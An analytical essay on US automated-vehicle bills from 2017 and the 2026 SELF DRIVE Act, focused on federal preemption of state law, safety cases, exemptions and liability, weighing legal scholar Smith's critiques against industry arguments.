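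Smith liked the safety report requirement because it resembled his public safety case, and he stressed that the reports would add to a developer's existing duties. But neither bill would have let NHTSA delay testing or deployment while it reviewed a report. A company could submit a poor explanation and proceed unless NHTSA found a reason to use its other powers. Smith thought Congress could strengthen these provisions and give NHTSA the resources to engage with the reports.

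Labor groups worried about truck drivers' jobs persuaded both chambers to leave heavy trucks and buses out of the bills. Smith noted that a truck manufacturer could still seek exemptions for 2,500 vehicles a year, or deploy trucks that needed no exemption. Under some readings of the bills, it might also avoid having to submit safety reports. The exclusion could therefore have left manufacturers of automated trucks with fewer federal duties than manufacturers of automated cars.

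### What states could still regulate

The House bill would have prohibited any state law on the "design, construction, or performance" of automated vehicles unless it was identical to a federal standard. A savings clause protected state laws on registration, licensing, insurance, inspections, traffic and several other subjects, unless they unreasonably restricted design, construction or performance. Another sentence protected common law claims.

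In *The Senate's automated driving bill could squash state authority*, Smith called this preemption language modest and said its savings clause tried admirably to clarify the line between federal and state roles. "Modest" understates the language's reach. Suppose a state required robotaxis to detect a person trapped underneath them. No federal standard covers this, so the Safety Act's express clause would not preempt the rule. The House bill would have displaced it, because the rule could not be identical to a federal standard that didn't exist.

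The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) objected for similar reasons. When the Senate bill first appeared with the same language, NCSL urged legislators to ask Congress to reject it in *Senate Releases Bipartisan Autonomous Vehicle Legislation That Pre-empts States* (2017).

The Senate committee replaced it with language Smith considered much worse. An amendment from Bill Nelson, the committee's senior Democrat, barred states from regulating the design, construction or performance of automated vehicles on any of the nine safety-report subjects. The bill no longer had the House-style savings clause for registration, traffic and other matters. Smith called the result "breathtakingly broad" and argued that, on a plain reading, a state could no longer limit the data that automated vehicles collect, penalize them for speeding, or deregister an unsafe one.

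His speeding example follows because an automated driving system's performance is its driving. A speed limit regulates that performance, and accounting for traffic laws was one of the nine subjects. Still, a court might well have rejected this reading, because a company cannot report how its system accounts for "applicable traffic laws" if the same bill has made those laws inapplicable. Deregistration is a stronger example, because a state that deregisters a vehicle for driving dangerously is judging its performance, and nothing else in the text clearly protected the state's power to deregister it.

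### "Subject to" and injury suits

The Senate committee kept the Safety Act's existing savings clause for common law suits. It added that, "subject to" the ban on state regulation in subsection (b)(3)(A), nothing in the new preemption provision would exempt anyone from liability at common law or under state statutes that allow suits for damages.

Smith objected to the opening words, "subject to", because they give priority to the other provision. "Notwithstanding" would have given priority to the sentence protecting lawsuits. He illustrated the difference with one rule against using the television and a second allowing you, subject to the first, to watch *The Simpsons*. Under those rules, you probably can't watch it, at least on the television. If the second rule applied "notwithstanding" the first, you could.

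A pedestrian might sue, claiming that a robotaxi should have recognized her sooner. The company could argue that a verdict for her would be a state rule about performance, and that its safety report had to cover pedestrian detection. She would cite the sentence protecting lawsuits, and the company would answer that this sentence was subject to the ban.

She might still have won, because a court could have decided that the new ban, like the existing preemption clause in *Geier*, did not cover jury verdicts. But that reading would have left "subject to" with almost no effect, and courts generally try to give every phrase in a statute some effect. The committee also removed a sentence from the original Senate bill stating that it did not preempt common law claims. Smith's reading is the more natural one, and it would have given companies a serious defense.

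Supporters of the bill mostly answered other objections. The R Street Institute, a free-market group, praised the committee in *R Street applauds committee passage of self-driving car bill* for drawing "sensible, clear delineations" between state and federal responsibility, but did not discuss the liability sentence. The Competitive Enterprise Institute argued that vehicle design has long been a federal matter and that a patchwork of state rules would be harmful. It listed eight of the nine subjects the bill would preempt, omitting the one about traffic laws, and did not discuss the phrase "subject to."

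The Institute had a fair reply to the charge that preemption would last indefinitely, since the ban on state rules would end for each subject when NHTSA issued a standard on it. The Safety Act's ordinary preemption clause would then apply. But the bill set no end date for the ban if NHTSA issued nothing, and nine years later there is still no federal standard for how an automated system drives. Consumer Reports wanted states to keep the right to regulate these systems until federal rules existed.

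Senate staff came closest to answering Smith when they changed the bill's text. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Comparative Print of Text of S. 1885, AV START Act* (2018) shows that a December 2018 draft deleted the "subject to" phrase and specified that "performance" did not include compliance with traffic laws or with state rules on operating vehicles. An accompanying staff document, *Summary of Safety Improvements & Additional Edits* (2018), described the changes as clarifications. The new wording would have resolved the problem with speeding penalties and most of the problem with injury suits, though a company could still have argued about deregistration.

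### Why the bills failed

Thune and Peters, the Senate bill's lead sponsors, hoped to pass it by unanimous consent, which saves floor time but fails if a single senator objects. According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Contextualizing Current Congressional Efforts on Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), Dianne Feinstein of California led the opposition. She and four other Democrats wrote in March 2018 that they were concerned about preemption, exemptions, cybersecurity and privacy. Trial lawyers objected that companies could force injured passengers into arbitration, and cycling and pedestrian groups wanted more protection for people outside the vehicle.

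The December draft tried to satisfy many of them. It limited forced arbitration of injury claims, required companies to test whether their systems could detect cyclists and pedestrians, and extended safety reports to Level 2 driver assistance. Feinstein, Richard Blumenthal and Ed Markey still refused to support it. With only a few weeks left, some senators wanted to attach the bill to a year-end spending package, but Jan Schakowsky, a House Democrat who had backed the SELF DRIVE Act, opposed rushing it through that way. The Senate passed a short-term spending bill without it during a dispute over President Trump's border wall, and both automated driving bills expired when that Congress ended.

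## The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 and the case against preemption

Smith argued against preemption in general when he testified on automated vehicles before the Senate Commerce Committee on February 4, 2026. The next day, Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, introduced H.R. 7390, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026. In written answers to three Democratic senators on February 27, Smith listed twelve questions that the bill's preemption language left open.

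### What the bill would do

The *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require a company to develop a safety case before selling an automated driving system or a vehicle equipped with one. In the safety case, the company would present claims, arguments and evidence to support its conclusion that the system poses no unreasonable risk. It would describe the system's hardware and software, its hazard analysis, and the criteria it used to judge the system's performance. It would also explain how the system detects pedestrians and cyclists, responds to emergency vehicles and school buses, obeys local traffic laws, and comes to a safe stop.

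This is close to the safety case Smith had wanted companies to make public since 2016, except that it need not be public. The company would give the document to NHTSA on request, and the agency would not approve it before sale. NHTSA would have until September 30, 2027, to write the requirement into a federal safety standard. If it missed the deadline, it would have to explain why in a report to Congress.

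H.R. 7390 would keep the general cap of 2,500 exempted vehicles, which the 2017 bills would have raised, but it would make many exemptions unnecessary. NHTSA could no longer require a robotaxi to have manual controls or other equipment meant only for a human driver, as long as a passenger could order the vehicle to stop safely and then get out. A company could therefore certify any number of robotaxis without steering wheels. Smith's 2017 model law would have done much the same with existing standards, but H.R. 7390 would restrict future standards too.

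The bill would also open the testing exception to newcomers and let NHTSA authorize paid rides during a test. The agency could limit the number of vehicles, their mileage or their revenue to keep the test from becoming "de facto deployment." Those limits would partly close the testing loophole Smith noticed in 2017.

For automated vehicles, a national crash database would replace the standing general order. Companies would have to report their mileage every quarter, making it possible to calculate crash rates, but this requirement would end after five years. They would also have at least 30 days to report a crash, compared with five days for serious crashes now.

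The preemption clause would bar states and cities from having any law that "prohibits in whole or in part" a manufacturer from making, selling or importing an automated vehicle, or introducing it into interstate commerce, if the manufacturer has developed a safety case. States also could not require their own crash reports. They would keep authority over traffic laws, registration, safety and emissions inspections, congestion management, insurance, general consumer protection and the environment. Separate provisions would preserve common law suits and state laws on sales, distribution and repair.

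Under the bill, a state could no longer prohibit a vehicle once the company had written a safety case with the required contents, even if nobody at NHTSA had read it. Under the existing Safety Act, the express preemption clause displaces state law only after NHTSA has written a standard.

### What has happened in Congress

A House subcommittee approved the bill 12 to 11 on February 10. According to Smart Cities Dive (2026), Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, withdrew as a cosponsor and voted no, though she predicted that Congress would eventually agree on a bipartisan law. FastDemocracy's legislative tracker, *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), lists the subcommittee vote as the last action and shows only Republican cosponsors.

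Legislation on automated trucks has advanced further. On May 22 the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee voted 62 to 2 for the BUILD America 250 Act, a five-year, $580 billion bill to renew federal surface transportation programs. The bill would require a manufacturer to show that an automated truck or bus performs at least as safely as one with a human driver (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*). H.R. 7390 has no such benchmark. The BUILD America 250 Act would also require a human on board when the vehicle carried certain hazardous materials or mainly children, and it would apply the existing federal preemption of state truck-safety laws to automated trucks.

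Leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles car safety, hoped to add the SELF DRIVE Act to the final transportation package. In June the Senate Commerce Committee was reportedly drafting its own bill on both cars and trucks. But the House put off a floor vote on the package until after its August recess (Ogozalek, 2026, *Graves*), and Congress then extended the existing programs to December 11 (Obando, 2026, *Infrastructure contractors dodged a funding cliff, but another looms on Dec. 11*).

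Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January 2027. Rick Larsen, who will probably chair the House transportation committee, has said he won't start the surface transportation bill from scratch, so its truck provisions have a fair chance of returning. Wilson (2026), in *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*, reports that advocates want him to start over, partly because they think the bill's automated vehicle provisions would put untested vehicles on the road. H.R. 7390 will expire with this Congress unless it passes within weeks, and Democrats would control the committees that take up any successor.

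### Would preemption bring certainty?

Smith expects preemption to bring years of litigation, as the Safety Act's much shorter text did in *Geier* and *Williamson*. Companies would not know what states could still require until courts ruled.

Supporters answer that the current system is already uncertain and expensive. *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states* (Briceno, 2026) reports that Latta presented his bill as a way to set national safety standards. A company entering ten states may need to satisfy ten sets of rules on permits, reporting and police access, and it will keep paying to comply as the rules change, whereas a lawsuit over the meaning of a federal statute eventually ends.

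Smith replies that different state rules give companies a choice. Some prefer California for the certainty they believe it offers, others prefer Texas for its flexibility, and Waymo has chosen both. But Waymo can afford to comply with many sets of rules, and a smaller company would have more trouble. The supporters' argument is a good one for a clear national rule, but a weaker one for H.R. 7390, which leaves a lot unclear.

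### Who should act when federal standards lag?

Smith also argues that preemption could make roads less safe. States can order dangerous vehicles off the road, and juries can push manufacturers to adopt new technology when federal standards fall behind. He thinks automakers know how to manage lawsuits, even if they don't like them.

Supporters of preemption argue that vehicle design needs one expert regulator. Few states could hire enough specialists to evaluate an automated driving system, and different states might reach conflicting conclusions. Juries see the person a robotaxi injured, but not the people who avoided injury because a robotaxi replaced a worse human driver. Carney (2026), in *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, calls the industry that profits from crash injuries the biggest obstacle to the spread of safer cars.

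This argument would be more persuasive if NHTSA had a standard for how these systems drive and enough staff to enforce it. California suspended Cruise's permit within weeks of the 2023 crash. H.R. 7390 would put that kind of state power in doubt before NHTSA had a replacement for it.

The dispute over juries matters less for this bill because the bill preserves common law suits, though not very neatly. It says that compliance with the provisions it cites doesn't exempt anyone from liability. But one of those provisions only gives US DOT the power to write regulations, so, as Smith points out, no company could comply with it.

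### Competition with China

H.R. 7390's stated purposes include continued American leadership in automated driving, and at the February hearing others linked preemption to China. Smith told the senators he didn't understand why. Congress cannot preempt Chinese law, and in China a company must negotiate with each city where it wants to run vehicles without a safety driver. Smith credits the American industry's success to federal research decades ago, and thinks America's credibility problem abroad has nothing to do with federalism.

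The better version of the China argument is that expanding nationwide under one set of rules would help American companies gather more data, build vehicles more cheaply, and compete in other countries. This seems plausible, but Chinese companies have grown without such uniformity at home. They are also not about to take the American market while states argue over permits, because tariffs and technology restrictions already effectively keep their cars out. Claims Journal's *Bill to Ban Chinese Cars Headed for Vote Next Week, Moreno Says* (2026) reports that Congress may soon ban connected Chinese vehicles by statute.

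### Local bans as a release valve

Smith's most unusual argument is that local power to restrict automated vehicles works like a "steam release valve on a boiler." People who feel they are losing control can act locally, which makes a larger backlash less likely. He would advise against a ban because he considers conventional driving far more dangerous, but he wants communities to have the choice. He expects the industry to survive a few local bans like the one on cars on Mackinac Island, a Michigan resort.

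He adds that cities already subsidize automated driving. Local officials give companies school maps and information about special events, and first responders wake sleeping passengers and move stuck vehicles. In return, these officials want realistic disaster plans and some way to penalize moving violations.

Supporters of preemption worry that local bans will lead to more traffic deaths. Gus Bilirakis, the Florida Republican who chairs the House subcommittee, said automated vehicles could save lives by reducing human error, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). Suppose a city has 40 traffic deaths a year, and robotaxis could take over a tenth of the driving and cause half as many deaths per mile as human drivers. Banning them would then lead to about two more deaths a year than allowing them.

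Local restrictions may also have little to do with safety. In November 2026, a District of Columbia Council committee delayed a vote on automated vehicle deployment during a debate over jobs as well as public safety, as Collins (2026) reported in *Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee*. If robotaxis turn out to be much safer than human drivers, delays like this one will lead to preventable crashes.

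Smith offers no evidence that local restrictions prevent a larger backlash, and a ban in one city could encourage others. California provides a little evidence for his view. State agencies issue robotaxi permits there, not cities. DiFeliciantonio (2026) reports in *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* that the city took its complaints to Washington after traffic jams on July 4 and trouble during power outages. The pressure persisted even though the city lacked the power to act on it.

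### What the preemption clause leaves unclear

Several of Smith's twelve questions could decide whether the clause displaces most state regulation of automated vehicles or very little.

He asks, for example, which companies count as manufacturers. Suppose one company builds an ordinary van, another writes the driving software, and a third installs the software in its own vans and sells rides. If the term is read narrowly, perhaps none of them would be a manufacturer required to develop a safety case, but if it is read broadly, all three might be, and states could lose authority over each.

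Smith also asks whether a state could require an automated driving company, or its system, to hold the equivalent of a driving license. Licensing drivers is among the oldest state powers, but it is not on the bill's list of protected subjects. The 2017 House bill did protect licensing, so a company could argue that Congress left it out of the new bill on purpose. Under that reading, California's permits might be preempted.

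The ban and the list of exceptions also omit operation. If "introducing" a vehicle into interstate commerce doesn't include operating it, a state could let a company sell robotaxis but forbid anyone to operate them. If it does, the clause could preempt almost any state rule about where and when robotaxis drive. Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* summarizes the clause as preventing states from restricting these vehicles, which is closer to the broad reading. Yet the bill protects traffic laws, and Smith wonders whether a state could use one to require an attentive human driver in every vehicle, which would ban driverless cars.

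The same problem affects ride services. A manufacturer that runs its own robotaxis might argue that a state permit for ride-hailing companies prohibits it "in part" from putting vehicles into commerce, while a competitor that bought its vehicles from another company might still need the permit.

Finally, Smith asks what happens to a safety case after one year or ten. Federal safety standards generally apply to new vehicles, so a court might conclude that the company only had to make its case at the time of sale. The bill calls for a safety case for each version of a system, which would probably cover major software changes. But a company might learn from a crash that its original reasoning was wrong and still not change the software. It is unclear whether the bill would require the company to revise its safety case, or whether a state could.

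### A robotaxi in front of a fire station

Suppose a robotaxi with no steering wheel stalls in front of a fire station. The firefighters call the company's remote assistant, but they are wearing bulky gloves and can't hear over the sirens. The city then passes a law requiring every robotaxi on its streets to have backup controls that a trained firefighter can unlock and use to move the vehicle slowly. Smith supports access to such controls, with safeguards. He thinks instructions alone are not enough because firefighters may not have time to find the right ones, and NHTSA's database for electric vehicles already has 636 emergency guides.

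Under H.R. 7390, the company would argue that the city had prohibited "in part" the introduction of a vehicle with a safety case. The city would answer that it regulated only operation, which the clause doesn't mention, and that moving stalled vehicles is congestion management, which the bill protects. Both arguments are reasonable, but if congestion management covers equipment, a city could demand almost any feature that might prevent a traffic jam.

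The city could win on those points and still lose the case. The list of protected subjects limits only the preemption paragraph, and the provision on manual controls is elsewhere in the bill. The company could argue that Congress wanted robotaxis without such controls and that the city was frustrating this purpose. The city would reply that the provision restricts only NHTSA. A court would have to decide, as in *Geier*, how much weight to give Congress's purpose.

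There is a good case for a national rule here, since firefighters and manufacturers would both suffer if every city chose a different device. But NHTSA might be unable to write one, because H.R. 7390 would stop it from requiring controls meant only for a human driver. The agency could argue that emergency controls have another purpose, but the company could reply that a firefighter moving a vehicle is driving it. The bill could therefore block both the local rule and the federal one.

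### Accessibility and forced arbitration

Smith worries that the clause would also displace local rules requiring robotaxis to serve people with disabilities. Accessibility isn't on the list of protected subjects. A human driver can secure a wheelchair, but an automated driving system only drives, and the company may not provide that kind of help another way. Smith wants Congress to make companies address accessibility in their safety cases and to have NHTSA prioritize exemption requests for vehicles with inclusive designs.

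He objects to forced arbitration because it keeps injured or mistreated customers out of court and often prevents them from suing as a group. A blind passenger with no other way to travel cannot realistically refuse the company's terms. The Supreme Court has interpreted federal arbitration law to override many state protections, so Congress would have to act. H.R. 7390 preserves common law liability but does not address arbitration, so a passenger entitled to compensation could still be unable to seek it from a jury.

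### What Smith wants from Congress

Smith told the senators that he had read many versions of preemption language over the years, and that their effect and even their intent had been unclear to him "in every case." In 2017 he was more positive, calling the House bill's language modest and praising its savings clause for trying to clarify the federal and state roles. The two statements don't quite contradict each other, since he could praise the attempt even if the result was unclear, but their tone is very different.

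The 2017 House text was arguably broader than H.R. 7390. It covered state laws on design, construction or performance generally, while H.R. 7390 covers laws that prohibit vehicles or require crash reports. But it is easier to tell whether a law concerns a vehicle's design than whether it prohibits the vehicle "in part," since most regulations prohibit something.

Smith would rather have Congress direct and fund US DOT's work than restrict what states can do. He predicts that if federal officials regulated automated driving carefully and gave states and cities confidence, many would "happily defer" and others would fill in the gaps. Arizona already relies largely on companies' statements that they comply with the law. California, one of the states the industry cares about most, seems less likely to give up its permits.

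H.R. 7390 would give US DOT some of the direction Smith wants, including a deadline for a safety-case standard, but it provides no funding for the work. NHTSA has missed many such deadlines. Smith calls preemption "at best premature," which leaves open whether Congress could displace particular state rules later, once NHTSA had its own standards and there was evidence that those rules were causing problems.
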